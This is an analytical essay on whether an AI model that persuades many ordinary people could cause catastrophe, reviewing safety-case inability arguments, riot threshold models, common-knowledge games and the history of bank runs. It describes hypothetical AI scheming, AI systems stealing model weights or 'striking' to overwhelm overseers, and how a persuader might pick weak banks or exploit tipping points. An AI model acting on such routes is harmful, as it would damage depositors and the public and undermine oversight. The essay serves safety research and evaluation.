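# Can many persuaded people cause a catastrophe by ordinary actions alone?

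## What does it mean to say that persuaded people need special means?

A bank run happens when many depositors withdraw their money from the same bank at about the same time. The bank has lent out most of that money, so it cannot pay everyone at once, and if enough depositors come within a few days it has to close. The depositors don't need a weapon, a password or a degree to cause this, since each of them only withdraws their own savings.

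Bank runs are relevant to AI safety, the field concerned with preventing serious harm from artificial intelligence. Developers often defend a system by arguing that it is too weak to cause a catastrophe because, for example, it cannot design a pathogen or break into a power grid. But a system that can talk could persuade people to do the harm for it. One reply is that persuaded people are no great danger unless they have *special means*: weapons, rare expertise, privileged access or command over others. Most people have none of these and can perform only *ordinary acts*, which are open to almost any adult, such as withdrawing a deposit, selling a share, voting, joining a crowd or staying away from work. The depositors, however, needed only ordinary acts. Whether cases like theirs defeat the reply depends on what it claims and on the kind of argument it is meant to protect.

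### Safety cases and inability arguments

That kind of argument belongs to a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a given setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces the practice to industries such as energy, petrochemicals and transport, after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led people to doubt that following a rulebook made a plant safe. A safety case has to state its objectives (how much risk is acceptable), its arguments, its evidence and the scope within which all of this holds. The system is presumed unsafe unless the developer can argue otherwise. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), safety cases were part of leading AI developers' safety policies by March 2026.

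*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the possible safety arguments into four kinds, using the example of a diamond that a robber might steal. The diamond may be safe because the robber is an infant who cannot walk (inability), because he is in jail (control), because he does not steal (trustworthiness), or because the head of the security firm vouches for the arrangements (deference). An *inability argument* is the part of a safety case meant to show that the system could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried. It has to hold with no guards, even if someone put the system on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) described inability arguments as the core of safety cases up to that time.

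Clymer and colleagues describe how to argue that an AI system is unable to cause an unacceptable outcome. A red team, meaning people whose job is to think like an attacker, lists the strategies by which the system or its users could bring about that outcome. Testing these strategies directly would be reckless, because a model able to make a bioweapon might make one during the test. So for each strategy the red team designs a *proxy task*, a safe test chosen so that a system that fails it could not carry out the strategy. The developer then shows that the system fails these tests.

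A failure by itself proves little, because a clumsy prompt can hide an ability and a sufficiently advanced system might hide one on purpose. The system therefore has to keep failing after fine-tuning, which here means extra training on examples of humans doing the task well, and for as long as it is in use. The red team also has to be roughly as good at thinking up strategies as the system and its malicious users are. Clymer and colleagues admit that this is hard to show and that red teams will inevitably miss some threats. Failing a proxy task is evidence only about the strategy behind it, so the tests don't cover any strategy the red team missed.

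The examples they give all run through technical skill:

- A terrorist asks a chatbot for detailed instructions for a bioweapon. The proxy task is to score above 50 per cent on a set of questions about bioweapon development.
- AI systems copy themselves across the internet, earning their keep, until they have substantial money. The proxy task is to open an account on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, using a web browser.
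- AI systems break into a laboratory's servers and carry off the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of a more powerful and hostile system. The proxy task is to spot weaknesses in login security from a list of relevant information.

In all three, the harm does not depend on how many people do something. It would be unfair to make too much of this, since the table is labeled as illustrative and not exhaustive. Clymer and colleagues also consider harms that depend on numbers, but the actors are AI systems rather than people. They worry about systems that misbehave all at once to overwhelm their overseers, or that "go on strike" after hospitals and electric grids have come to depend on them.

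### The claim, premise by premise

Persuasion makes trouble for this whole method. For any task whatever, as *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) points out, a model could in principle succeed by writing messages that persuade a person to do it. Taken without limit, that would sink every inability argument: a model that flunks the hacking test might still talk a hacker into the job. The natural way to contain the damage is to ask what the persuaded people could actually do. Spelled out, the *special-means claim* comes to this:

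1. The AI system lacks the technical capabilities needed to cause a catastrophe, and cannot pass them on to anyone else.
2. Persuading people adds only what those people can do.
3. People without special means cannot cause a catastrophe, however many of them act.
4. So persuading people without special means opens no new route to catastrophe.

This claim is a reconstruction from pieces that appear in published work, and the whole should not be attributed to any particular author. It matters because testing only for technical skills and the persuasion of a few powerful people is enough only if something like it is true. If the claim holds, a developer concerned about persuasion needs to check whether the system can give special means to someone who lacks them, as in the bioweapon example, and whether it can persuade someone who already has them.

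The first premise is empirical, and it is already in doubt for the strongest systems. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that leading models have overtaken PhD-level experts at helping to develop virology lab protocols, and that some are increasingly able to carry out cyberattacks on their own. A developer of such a model would probably have to rely on control measures instead. But many systems are weaker, and a developer may also remove dangerous technical knowledge from a strong system or withhold it. The special-means claim matters for these systems, which could be poor at virology and still very good at talking to people.

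Premise 2 looks close to a truism. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes the related point that until robots are as dexterous and as common as humans, a rogue AI would have to rely on humans to act in the physical world. Its helpers' abilities would then limit what it could do there. One might object that a persuader also supplies timing and coordination, which the same people would lack on their own. Whether timing and coordination count as special means is a separate dispute.

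The argument depends mainly on premise 3, which ordinary acts could make false. On a weak reading, the premise says that no *single* person without special means can cause a catastrophe, which is very nearly true by definition. On a strong reading, it says that no *number* of such people can. The argument needs the strong reading because a system that talks with millions of users could persuade more than one of them.

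The claim that one persuaded person needs special means is easily confused with the claim that many do, because numbers make little difference in the threats that safety researchers discuss most. A thousand people with no laboratory training are not much closer to a working pathogen than one is. Numbers do matter for bank withdrawals, since one saver who empties an account does nothing to a bank, but enough savers doing the same will close it. So confidence in premise 3 may come from having thought mainly about weapons.

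Some writers on dangerous capabilities seem not to accept premise 3. Kaj Sotala's *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (2018) lists social manipulation alongside cyberwarfare and biological warfare as a capability that could inflict major damage. Karnofsky's *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024) proposes six capabilities that should trigger costly precautions, including a dramatic rise in the cost-effectiveness of professional persuasion. He measures this by the number of people who change their vote, or take some other specific action, per dollar spent, regardless of whether those people have weapons or passwords. The inclusion of persuasion in these lists doesn't show that a crowd of ordinary people could reach any particular level of harm, but it does show that premise 3 needs defending.

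### One insider or many ordinary people

Persuasion can lead to disaster in two ways, and only one of them is relevant to premise 3. Balesni and colleagues mention both in one threat scenario about scheming, their word for an AI system covertly and strategically pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Such a system might influence many people, and through them elections and public attitudes to safety rules. Or it might persuade, manipulate or coerce a few very influential people, such as top politicians or company executives.

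Balesni and colleagues note that developers already evaluate persuasion in general, and they propose also testing for "targeted high-stakes persuasion", the ability to push high-value individuals into extreme actions. They have in mind people in positions of power, people with access to critical infrastructure and people who handle weapons of mass destruction, all of whom have special means. A system could fail every test of this ability, and that would be almost no evidence about how many savers it could persuade to withdraw their money from a bank. Balesni and colleagues also say that the list of capabilities behind an inability argument has to be complete, and that there is no agreed procedure for ensuring this.

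Accidents show how much a single person with the right access can do. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reviews a published argument by Google DeepMind that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm through scheming. One step in that argument was that severe harm would require stealth at the level of the most skilled humans. In response, the review cites two accidents in which nobody was hiding anything. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows machines and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million.

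These are good counterexamples to the step about stealth, but not to premise 3. The reviewers themselves say that access to a privileged pathway and the failure of ordinary controls mattered in both cases. An engineer whom an AI system persuaded to send out such an update would have special means, so the special-means claim already covers this case. A counterexample to premise 3 would have to be a catastrophe caused by people doing only what almost anyone could do. Some cases will be mixed, such as a bank run in which a corporate treasurer moves hundreds of millions of dollars alongside thousands of small savers. Such a case counts against premise 3 only if the small savers would have been enough without the treasurer.

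### How much harm makes a catastrophe

Clymer and colleagues define a catastrophe as "large-scale devastation of a specified severity", such as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. (They have a separate test for when an AI system counts as the cause.) Whoever writes the safety case sets the threshold, and people have chosen very different ones.

Barrett and colleagues found no definition of severe harm in the DeepMind argument, so they defined it as a single incident with losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties. Knight Capital's $460 million loss, one of their two counterexamples, does not meet that definition. Karnofsky looks for threats with a substantial likelihood of more than $10 billion in damage to society, or a nontrivial likelihood of more than $100 billion. Buhl and colleagues use two thresholds. Their sketch of a safety case concerns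 events that kill at least 1,000 people, and the developer has to show that the yearly probability of causing one is below one in ten million. Their general description of catastrophic harm starts at tens of thousands of lives or hundreds of billions of dollars, though it also includes "significant adverse disruption to the social and political order".

Suppose a run on a bank costs $3 billion. That is severe harm by Barrett and colleagues' standard and a catastrophe by the example Clymer and colleagues give. It is less than a third of Karnofsky's lower figure and around a hundredth of what Buhl and colleagues have in mind. A riot that kills 300 people meets Barrett and colleagues' standard but falls short of the thousands of deaths in Clymer and colleagues' example and of both levels in Buhl and colleagues' paper. An election or a general strike might qualify under the clause about social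 and political order without any deaths, but only if someone can say how much disruption is "significant".

The damage from a bank run is the loss caused by the bank's failure, for example when assets are sold too cheaply or firms can no longer get loans. The dollar amount withdrawn does not measure this damage, because a saver who moves $1,000 from one bank to another has destroyed nothing.

So whether premise 3 is true can depend on how much harm counts as a catastrophe. A run on a single bank might cause $1 billion in losses, which would make the premise false at that threshold, but it is hard to see how withdrawals, votes or strikes could cause human extinction. A developer can defend the premise by choosing a higher threshold, but the safety case then gives no assurance about harms below it.

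## How can harmless individual acts add up to a disaster?

Whether ordinary acts could reach any of these levels of harm depends on how the acts combine. In the simplest case, harm grows in proportion to the number of people. If each boycotter spends $100 less at a chain of shops, a thousand boycotters cost the chain $100,000 and a million cost it $100 million. It would take ten million to reach $1 billion, the figure Barrett and colleagues use for severe harm. Even then, much of the money would not be lost to society, because the shoppers would spend it elsewhere.

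Other harms occur only when the number of acts passes a threshold, and then they occur in full. A candidate who trails by 10,000 votes still loses with 9,000 more votes but wins with 10,001 more. A *buffer* is whatever absorbs the acts before they cause harm. In the election it is the rival's lead, and in a bank run it is mainly the bank's cash.

People can also have more reason to act when they expect more others to do the same. A depositor can safely leave his savings in the bank if he thinks everyone else will, but if he expects a crowd tomorrow, he has reason to withdraw his today, because the last in line may get nothing. A bank can therefore fail because enough depositors think it will and withdraw their money. The Diamond–Dybvig model, the classic economic account of bank runs, has this structure.

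Someone who wants to cause a bank run has to persuade only some of the depositors, because the sight of them withdrawing their money may lead the rest to do the same, whereas the organizer of a boycott has to persuade everyone who takes part.

### Granovetter's crowd

The standard model of how some people's acts lead others to join in comes from the sociologist Mark Granovetter. His *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) assigns each person a threshold, the number or proportion of others they would have to see join a riot before joining it themselves. Thresholds differ because people differ in what they gain from rioting and in how much they fear arrest, which becomes less likely as the riot grows. The same reasoning applies to workers deciding whether to strike and to people deciding whether to leave a boring lecture.

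Granovetter imagines 100 people in a square, each with a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins, then the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, the first window still breaks, but nobody will join a single rioter, so the riot ends there. Newspapers would report "a crowd of radicals" in the first square and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, though the two crowds are almost identical.

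To state the rule behind the example, let r(t) be the share of the crowd rioting at time t, and F(x) the share whose threshold is x or lower. Then r(t + 1) = F[r(t)], and the riot stops growing when it reaches a share r for which F(r) = r.

The same effect appears when the thresholds are less evenly spaced. Granovetter also tried a bell curve with an average threshold of 25 and varied only the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the thresholds spread around that average. As the standard deviation increases to about 12.2, the final number of rioters rises gradually to about six. Just above 12.2, it jumps to nearly 100. A pollster who measured only the average willingness to riot would find no difference between the crowds on either side of that point.

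So average opinion may be a poor guide to what a crowd will do. This helps a persuader who can tell where a small change would have a large effect. In the square where the riot stalled, persuading any one bystander to break a second window would set off everyone else. But a persuader who doesn't know the thresholds could waste his effort on a crowd that was never going to act.

Large riots in the model are also easy to disrupt. Suppose a city's population has the evenly spread thresholds of the first square, and crowds of 100 form at random. Granovetter calculates that 37 per cent of the crowds will contain no one with threshold 0, and another 14 per cent will contain one such person but nobody with threshold 1. About half of the crowds therefore end with one rioter or none. When he gave friends more influence than strangers, the most common result in the first square was a single rioter.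 *Exact Solution of Granovetter's Threshold Model for a Finite Population* (2026) finds that for a whole class of threshold distributions, one instigator is not enough to start large-scale action.

Some of this fragility comes from the unrealistic assumption that people follow their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, simulated crowds whose members sometimes join too early or hang back too long, with an average error rate of 3 per cent. They used Granovetter's bell curve at the critical spread of 12.2. Without errors, a quarter of the crowds of 100 rioted almost to the last person and the rest stalled. With errors, practically all crowds of that size reached a full riot within 25 rounds, and crowds of 1,000 took only ten. Sooner or later somebody joins early and fills the gap where the riot would have stopped. Groups of ten stayed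 unpredictable because they offer fewer chances for such an error.

If real people are like this, a persuader facing a large and fairly willing population can raise the general level of willingness and wait, without having to find the weak spot. But these results come from simulations, and Macy and Evtushenko point out that Granovetter's original article contained no empirical test either.

### Common knowledge

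In Granovetter's square, people can see who has joined. Often, though, people have to decide before they can see this, so their choice depends on whether they expect others to act. In *Rational Ritual*, the political scientist Michael Chwe (2001) examines what creates that expectation and argues that receiving a message is not enough when each person wants to take part only if others do.

In his example, two co-workers are separated on a packed bus. A friend on the sidewalk shouts to them both to come for a drink. Each would like to go, but only with the other. The one at the back hears the shout but can't tell whether his colleague heard it, so he stays on the bus. Even if he sees her look up, he doesn't know whether she knows that he heard, and if she doesn't, she may stay on too. The invitation works reliably only if it is *common knowledge*, meaning that each knows about it, each knows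 that the other knows, each knows that the other knows that, and so on. Ceremonies, rallies and big televised events create common knowledge because everyone in the audience is aware of the rest of the audience.

An obvious objection is that nobody thinks through endless layers of "she knows that I know". Economic theory suggests that they may not have to. A *global game* is a model in which each player gets a slightly inaccurate private reading of the true situation and has to guess what the others will do. In the simplest version that Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, describe, staying out pays nothing and joining pays

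θ − 1 + l

where θ (theta) measures how favorable the circumstances are and l is the share of other people who join. If θ is above 1, joining pays even for someone who acts alone. If θ is below 0, it never pays. In between, it pays if everyone joins and loses money if nobody does, so either outcome could sustain itself. When everybody knows θ exactly, the theory can't say which will happen.

Small errors in the private readings remove this ambiguity. Someone on the edge of joining has no idea whether the others' readings are higher or lower than his, so he expects about half of them to join. With l at ½, joining is better for him if θ is above ½. The only stable strategy is for everyone to join when their reading is above ½ and stay out when it is below. Each person can reach this strategy without working through the layers, by asking what would be best if he knew nothing about how many others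 will join.

For a persuader, this means that a crowd's behavior depends on more than its mood. If people's private readings put θ at 0.1, a rumor would have to change their estimates a lot, whereas at 0.45 a small change could be enough.

Public news can influence people's actions more than private news containing the same evidence. It changes each person's view of θ and, because everyone has heard it, what each expects the others to do. Morris and Shin measure this extra influence with a "publicity multiplier." In their model, bad public news can keep people from joining even when their private readings are so accurate that the news hardly changes their own view of θ. This happens because each person still expects the others to be a little more pessimistic than he is.

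Some evidence for this comes from outside the models. Morris and Shin report an indirect test by Chwe, who used the price of television advertising. He guessed in advance which products people want more when others buy them, such as Apple computers and beer, and which they don't, such as batteries. Sellers of the first kind of product paid a premium for very large audiences.

The political scientist Eric Arias tested publicity more directly in a field experiment. According to Kumar's *How Media Influence Social Norms*, it took place in 2013 in San Bartolomé Quialana, a small indigenous community in Mexico, and used an hour-long audio soap opera about violence against women. Chwe's *Mark Zuckerberg wants people to understand common knowledge* (2015) reports that people who heard the program on a CD at home showed no significant change in attitude, but that it had an effect when played over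 the village loudspeaker or at a community meeting. The experiment measured attitudes in one close-knit village, so it is weak evidence about whether strangers in a city would act.

If publicity matters this much, private conversation is a poor way to start a run or a riot. An AI system that talks with a million people separately gives each person a message without showing them that anyone else received it. It could tell them that others had, but they would have to believe it. Alternatively, it could get some of them to do something that the others can see.

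### Tests of tipping points

A *tipping point* is the share of people who must act before others will join without further persuasion. *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) looked for one among 194 people recruited online and divided into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the members of a group met in random pairs, and each person proposed a name for a pictured face. Both earned money if their names matched and lost money if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then introduced confederates who kept using a different one.

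In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25 per cent, the old name survived, and on average only 6 per cent of the ordinary participants were using the new one at the end. In the five groups with 25 to 31 per cent, a majority adopted the new name, and in most of these groups the majority was large. In one pair of groups, a single additional confederate made the difference between failure and success.

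It would be a mistake to apply the 25 per cent figure to banks or riots. Centola and colleagues don't expect it to be universal, and earlier work proposed figures from 10 to 40 per cent. The participants were choosing a name, with small sums of money at stake. The confederates never wavered, whereas people who have only read a persuasive message probably would.

Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, put a threshold model to a harder test, with 1,020 students in 54 groups, most of them of 20 people. In each round, participants met in random pairs and chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more from blue. Then, one by one, their preferences switched, until everyone would have been better off if the whole group had moved to green. Pairs that failed to match paid a penalty, and it was heaviest for those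 who moved first. The tipping point in this game is

½ − ½ × (b ÷ p)

where b is the gain from choosing one's preferred color and p is the maximum penalty. The model predicted that groups would change if the tipping point was below about 35 per cent and stay stuck if it was above.

The model was right about 23 of the 24 groups. With a tipping point of 23 per cent, five of six groups changed to green. With 30 per cent, all six did, and with 43 per cent, none did. In six more groups, the participants set the penalty themselves. They set it too high, and only one of those groups changed. The researchers had estimated two of the model's parameters from the experiment, which makes the score a little less impressive, but a version they fitted to half of the conditions also predicted the others accurately.

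The researchers then kept the tipping point at 43 per cent and varied what people knew about each other. Some groups held a poll on which color members preferred. The poll changed nobody's payoffs, yet five of those six groups moved to green. Publicly telling other groups what most people preferred had a similar effect, and four of six changed. Faster feedback about what others were doing produced change in only one of six groups and reduced the number of attempts, probably because would-be leaders quickly saw that nobody was following. Someone who made forecasts from the payoffs without knowing about the poll would have been wrong about five of the six groups that held one.

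Outside the laboratory, nobody knows the payoffs either. Macy and Evtushenko mention the revolution in Iran, the collapse of the Soviet Union and the Arab Spring as events that surprised observers. A persuader would presumably find it just as hard to tell which population is close to its tipping point.

That gives only limited protection, because a persuader can try more than once. Granovetter works through a case in which each incident has a 10 per cent chance of turning into a large riot. After ten incidents, the chance that none has become a large riot is only 35 per cent. The calculation treats the incidents as independent, but a failed attempt could put the police or the public on guard. Still, an AI system that can easily address many crowds, or many banks' depositors, doesn't have to predict which of them will tip.

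### From people reached to harm

To compare bank runs, market panics and strikes, it helps to have one rough accounting for all of them. Ordinary acts cause harm of the kind that has a limit only if

people reached × extra share who act × stake per person × amplification > buffer

The terms mean the following:

- *People reached* is the number of different people who take in the message. Sending it to the same person five times doesn't make five.
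- The *extra share who act* is the share who do something because of the message, leaving out those who would have done it anyway. This is where measured response rates to AI persuasion belong.
- The *stake per person* is what each act contributes, in the same units as the buffer. For a bank it is dollars withdrawn, and for a strike it might be days of work.
- *Amplification* is the number of people who end up acting for each person directly persuaded, counting that person. If nobody follows, it is 1.
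- The *buffer* is what the target can absorb, such as the cash that a bank can raise in time.

A hypothetical bank can raise $400 million within a few days. A rumor reaches a million of its depositors and leads 1 per cent of them to withdraw $10,000 each, which comes to $100 million. If the amplification is 3, total withdrawals reach $300 million and the bank survives. With the same rumor, audience and direct response, an amplification of 5 brings the total to $500 million and the bank closes.

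Some harm begins when the left side exceeds the buffer, but the size of that harm has to be estimated separately. Harms such as the boycott have no buffer, so the left side is a measure of the damage.

Amplification is the hardest term to estimate because it varies, partly with how many people the persuader has already won over. If the thresholds in Granovetter's crowd of 100 average 25 with a standard deviation of 10, only one person riots without persuasion. Under his rule, persuading three more people to riot regardless of what others do brings the total to about five. That is four extra rioters for three persuaded, an amplification of 1.3. Persuading six brings in almost everyone, which raises the amplification above 16.

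The tipping point also limits how many people act for each one persuaded. This amplification can be very high only where a small minority can tip the rest. If a persuader must personally win over a quarter of the population before the rest will follow, it can't exceed four. Centola and colleagues' results fit this limit. In a group of 24 with six confederates, the success rates they observed correspond to an amplification between 3 and 4, and in the groups that failed it was barely above 1.

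The poll in Andreoni and colleagues' experiment showed that what people can see of each other also matters. The size of the buffer matters too. In Morris and Shin's model of an attack on a currency, larger foreign reserves make a collapse less likely because they discourage speculators from attacking. A large buffer therefore discourages people from acting as well as absorbing more of their acts, while news that the buffer is small encourages them to act.

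Small trials are therefore a poor guide to what a large campaign would do. In the crowd of 100, a test that persuaded three people would give an amplification of 1.3. Scaling up from that result would predict about nine rioters from six persuaded people, but the model gives nearly 100.

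## Can a false rumour bring down a sound bank?

A bank is *solvent* if its assets are worth at least as much as it owes. In theory, a solvent bank can still fail if it runs out of cash. The hypothetical bank that could raise $400 million closed for this reason, and its loans could all have been good. To raise more cash, it would have had to sell its loans in a hurry or call them in early, for less than the borrowers would eventually have paid.

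### A bank with 100 depositors

The Diamond–Dybvig model, which the economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig published in 1983, explains why people accept such an arrangement and why it is fragile. *Banks and Liquidity Creation* (Diamond, 2007) works through the model with small numbers.

A hundred people have $1 each. They can buy an asset that is worth $1 if they cash it in early and $2 if they wait. Twenty-five of them will turn out to need their money early, but nobody knows in advance which ones. A person who invests alone therefore ends up with either $1 or $2. Cautious people would give up part of the good outcome to improve the bad one, and a bank makes this possible. It collects the $100, buys the asset, and promises $1.28 to anyone who withdraws early. If only the 25 do so, the bank cashes in $32 of the asset to pay them. The remaining $68 doubles to $136, and each of the 75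 who waited gets about $1.81. (Diamond assumes that a person's satisfaction from c dollars is 1 − 1/c. On that scale the bank's customers average 0.391 and people who invest alone average 0.375, and $1.28 is the promise that makes the average highest.)

The trouble is that the bank can't tell who really needs the money, so it has to pay $1.28 to whoever asks first. If a share f of the depositors withdraw early, each of those who wait gets

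2 × (1 − 1.28f) ÷ (1 − f)

which falls as f rises:

| Early withdrawals out of 100 | Payment to each person who waits |
|---|---|
| 25 | $1.81 |
| 40 | $1.63 |
| 56 | $1.29 |
| 57 | $1.26 |
| 70 | $0.69 |
| 79 or more | nothing |

A depositor who doesn't need cash is better off waiting as long as fewer than 56.25 per cent of depositors withdraw. With 100 depositors, he should wait if he expects 56 to withdraw and join them if he expects 57. Since 25 will withdraw in any case, he has reason to join them if he believes that about 32 of the 75 patient depositors will panic.

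If all 100 depositors believe this, they all come to withdraw. The first 78 get their $1.28 each and the last 22 get almost nothing. Together the depositors receive $100, instead of the $168 they would have received if the patient ones had waited. The run destroys $68 of value, although the asset is as sound as before and each depositor acts sensibly given what the others are doing.

Small doubts don't start a run in this model, because a depositor who expects 27 withdrawals will still wait. Diamond concludes that a run requires something that nearly all depositors see and believe the others see, which is the common knowledge that Chwe describes. A newspaper story could be enough even if many readers know it is false, because they may expect other readers to act on it. This makes a rumour hard to correct, since the bank has to convince each depositor both that the story is wrong and that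 the others have been convinced.

### Two kinds of soundness

Diamond's bank has no money of its own and nobody to borrow from. Correia, Luck and Verner (2026), in *Bank Failures*, use a version that adds the owners' capital and the possibility of bad loans. Suppose that a bank owes its depositors D, holds cash C and has made loans of L, and that its loans will pay back θ for each dollar lent. The bank is insolvent, with or without a run, if

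θ < (D − C) ÷ L

If withdrawals exceed its cash, the bank has to close, and closing destroys a share ρ of what the loans are worth, perhaps because an outsider is worse at collecting them. A run can therefore bring the bank down if

θ < (D − C) ÷ ((1 − ρ) × L)

Suppose a bank has $90 million in deposits, $20 million in cash and $80 million in loans. It is solvent as long as the loans return at least 87.5 cents per dollar lent. But if closing the bank destroys a fifth of the loans' value, a run can bring it down whenever they would otherwise return less than about $1.09 per dollar lent. A bank whose loans would return exactly what it lent is therefore vulnerable even though it is solvent. If the owners had put in $20 million instead of $10 million, and deposits were $80 million, that threshold would drop to about 94 cents and the same bank would be safe. It would also be safe with the original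 deposits if other banks would lend it 95 cents for each dollar its loans are worth.

A "sound" bank can be merely solvent, or strong enough that depositors would gain nothing from a run. According to the theory, a false rumour can destroy a bank that is merely solvent. The theory can't be used to estimate how many banks are in that position or how often a rumour reaches one.

### Rumors that started runs

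*Case Studies of Bank Run in Financial Institutions* (Nagaoka and Takemura, 2008) describes a 1973 rumor that Japanese police traced back almost to its first words. Some high school girls joked that a *shinkin* bank, a local cooperative bank, was a dangerous place because of robbers and the like. As people repeated the joke, it turned into a rumor that Toyokawa Shinkin Bank was about to fail. The run began five days later. Customers withdrew about 2 billion yen, including 490 million yen in 1,650 transactions at a single branch. The run died down after the regional head of the Finance Ministry and the manager of the Bank of Japan's Nagoya branch put up a joint notice vouching for the bank. Nearby Toyohashi Shinkin Bank, whose name differs by one character, had stocked up on cash in case the panic spread there.

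Thirty years later a woman in her twenties sent an email claiming that the Bank of Saga would go bankrupt on December 26, 2003. Recipients forwarded it. By the evening of the 25th about 200 people were waiting at the head office's cash machines, and passersby who saw the line joined it. Nagaoka and Takemura put the extra withdrawals, compared with the same day a year earlier, at 18 billion yen in 32,000 transactions. The average was about 560,000 yen, or some $5,000, which an ordinary household might well have in the bank. Both Japanese banks were sound, and both survived.

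In three European cases, customers rushed to withdraw money after rumours spread, but the bank survived. In December 2011 a rumour on social media that Swedbank was in trouble sent Latvians to its cash machines over a weekend. The bank kept refilling the machines, the authorities denied the story, and the run faded within days. In June 2014 anonymous messages about Bulgarian banks helped to set off a run on First Investment Bank, whose customers withdrew about 800 million leva (some €400 million) in one day. The European Commission approved a government credit line of 3.3 billion leva for the banking system. In May 2019 WhatsApp messages urged customers of Metro Bank in London to empty their accounts and safe-deposit boxes, and queues formed at several branches. The bank denied the story and raised £375 million from investors the following week.

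The difference is that each of these rumours followed true bad news about the same bank or another one. Latvia's regulator had closed another bank, Krājbanka, a few weeks earlier because money was missing. Bulgaria's central bank had taken over Corporate Commercial Bank the week before, and that bank never reopened. Metro Bank had admitted in January that it had understated the riskiness of some of its loans. People who had just learned that one bank's accounts were false, or that their own bank had made a large mistake, had some reason to take an anonymous message seriously.

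The survival of these five banks doesn't establish much, since the cases are famous partly because the banks turned out to be fine. In *Bank Runs With and Without Bank Failure*, Correia, Luck and Verner (2026) used language models to search 372 million newspaper articles and found 3,984 runs on individual American banks between 1863 and 1934. Federal deposit insurance did not yet exist, so depositors had good reason to be nervous. In 53 of the runs on national banks (those with a federal charter), newspapers blamed a specific piece of false information or a misunderstanding. In one case, a newspaper confused the First National Bank of Minneapolis with the First National Bank of Memphis. In Los Angeles in 1910, a run started after a famous boxer came to make a deposit and people mistook the crowd around him for panicked depositors.

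About six of these 53 runs (11 per cent) ended in failure. None of the banks that failed was in the top third for financial health. One of them, the First National Bank of Clovis, New Mexico, failed after what several newspapers described as a false rumour in January 1924. The rumour may have been false in its details, but the bank was unsound. After it failed, examiners rated all of its assets as doubtful, and depositors recovered only 29 cents on the dollar.

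This is the most direct evidence on whether a false rumour can bring down a sound bank, and it mostly suggests that it can't, but it is weaker than it looks. If about a third of the 53 banks were strong, zero failures among 18 or so would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to 15 per cent. The selection also favours banks that survived, because a newspaper is more likely to call a rumour false when the bank is still open a week later.

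### Most banks that fail were already weak

The wider record is consistent with this. Correia and colleagues found that a run of any kind raised a national bank's chance of failing that year by 38 percentage points. The increase was 59 points for the weakest tenth of banks and about 10 for the strongest tenth. They regard the 10 points as an upper bound because published accounts can miss fraud and recent losses. Banks that survived had often paid out conspicuously, sometimes with a "truckload of cash" arriving at the door, or had borrowed from other banks. In 28 per cent of the runs that did not end in failure, the bank closed temporarily and then reopened, often after an outside examination.

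An earlier paper by the same economists, *Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025), examines bank failures using the balance sheets of about 37,000 American banks from 1863 to 2024, more than 5,000 of which failed. Failing banks had typically been losing money for years and relying more and more on expensive borrowing, which made failure predictable. Given one bank that would fail within a year and one that would not, a simple model using published accounts picks the right one 86 per cent of the time for the period before federal deposit insurance and 90 to 95 per cent of the time since. Failures that involved a run were about as predictable as the others, which would be unlikely if runs struck healthy banks at random.

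A weak bank may still be solvent, so Correia and colleagues also looked at how much money receivers (the officials who wind up a failed bank) eventually collected. If closing a bank destroys none of its value, runs on solvent banks account for less than 8 per cent of failures before deposit insurance. If closing destroys 20 per cent of its value, the share rises to 22 per cent. Correia and colleagues consider both assumptions extreme. They also report that bank examiners at the time named a run or a shortage of cash in fewer than 20 of the more than 2,000 failures for which they recorded a cause.

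These findings weaken the Diamond–Dybvig story considerably, but they don't rule it out. For the roughly 2,750 national banks for which the data show withdrawals before failure, 8 to 22 per cent would mean that runs might have closed about 220 to 600 solvent banks.

A rumour may hit a bank at random, but a persuader could read the same public accounts as the economists and target a bank that is solvent but weak. If he chose an insolvent bank, the most damaging message would be true, and he would be responsible only for making it fail sooner. The effect of an earlier failure can be large or small. Insolvent banks sometimes stay open for years while their losses grow, so closing them early may even save money.

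### Silicon Valley Bank

The fastest large bank run on record began with accurate information. Silicon Valley Bank, a California lender to technology startups, had put much of its deposits into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. On March 8, 2023, it announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling bonds and planned to raise new capital. The next day its customers withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of its deposits. They had asked for another $100 billion by the following morning, when regulators closed the bank. More than 90 per cent of the deposits were uninsured because they were above the $250,000 federal limit.

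At that speed the bank's buffer hardly mattered, because by the previous section's accounting the bank would have needed to find $142 billion in two days. Silicon Valley Bank's customers could withdraw their money using their phones, whereas Toyokawa's run took five days to begin and people then had to stand in line, which gave officials time to put up their notices.

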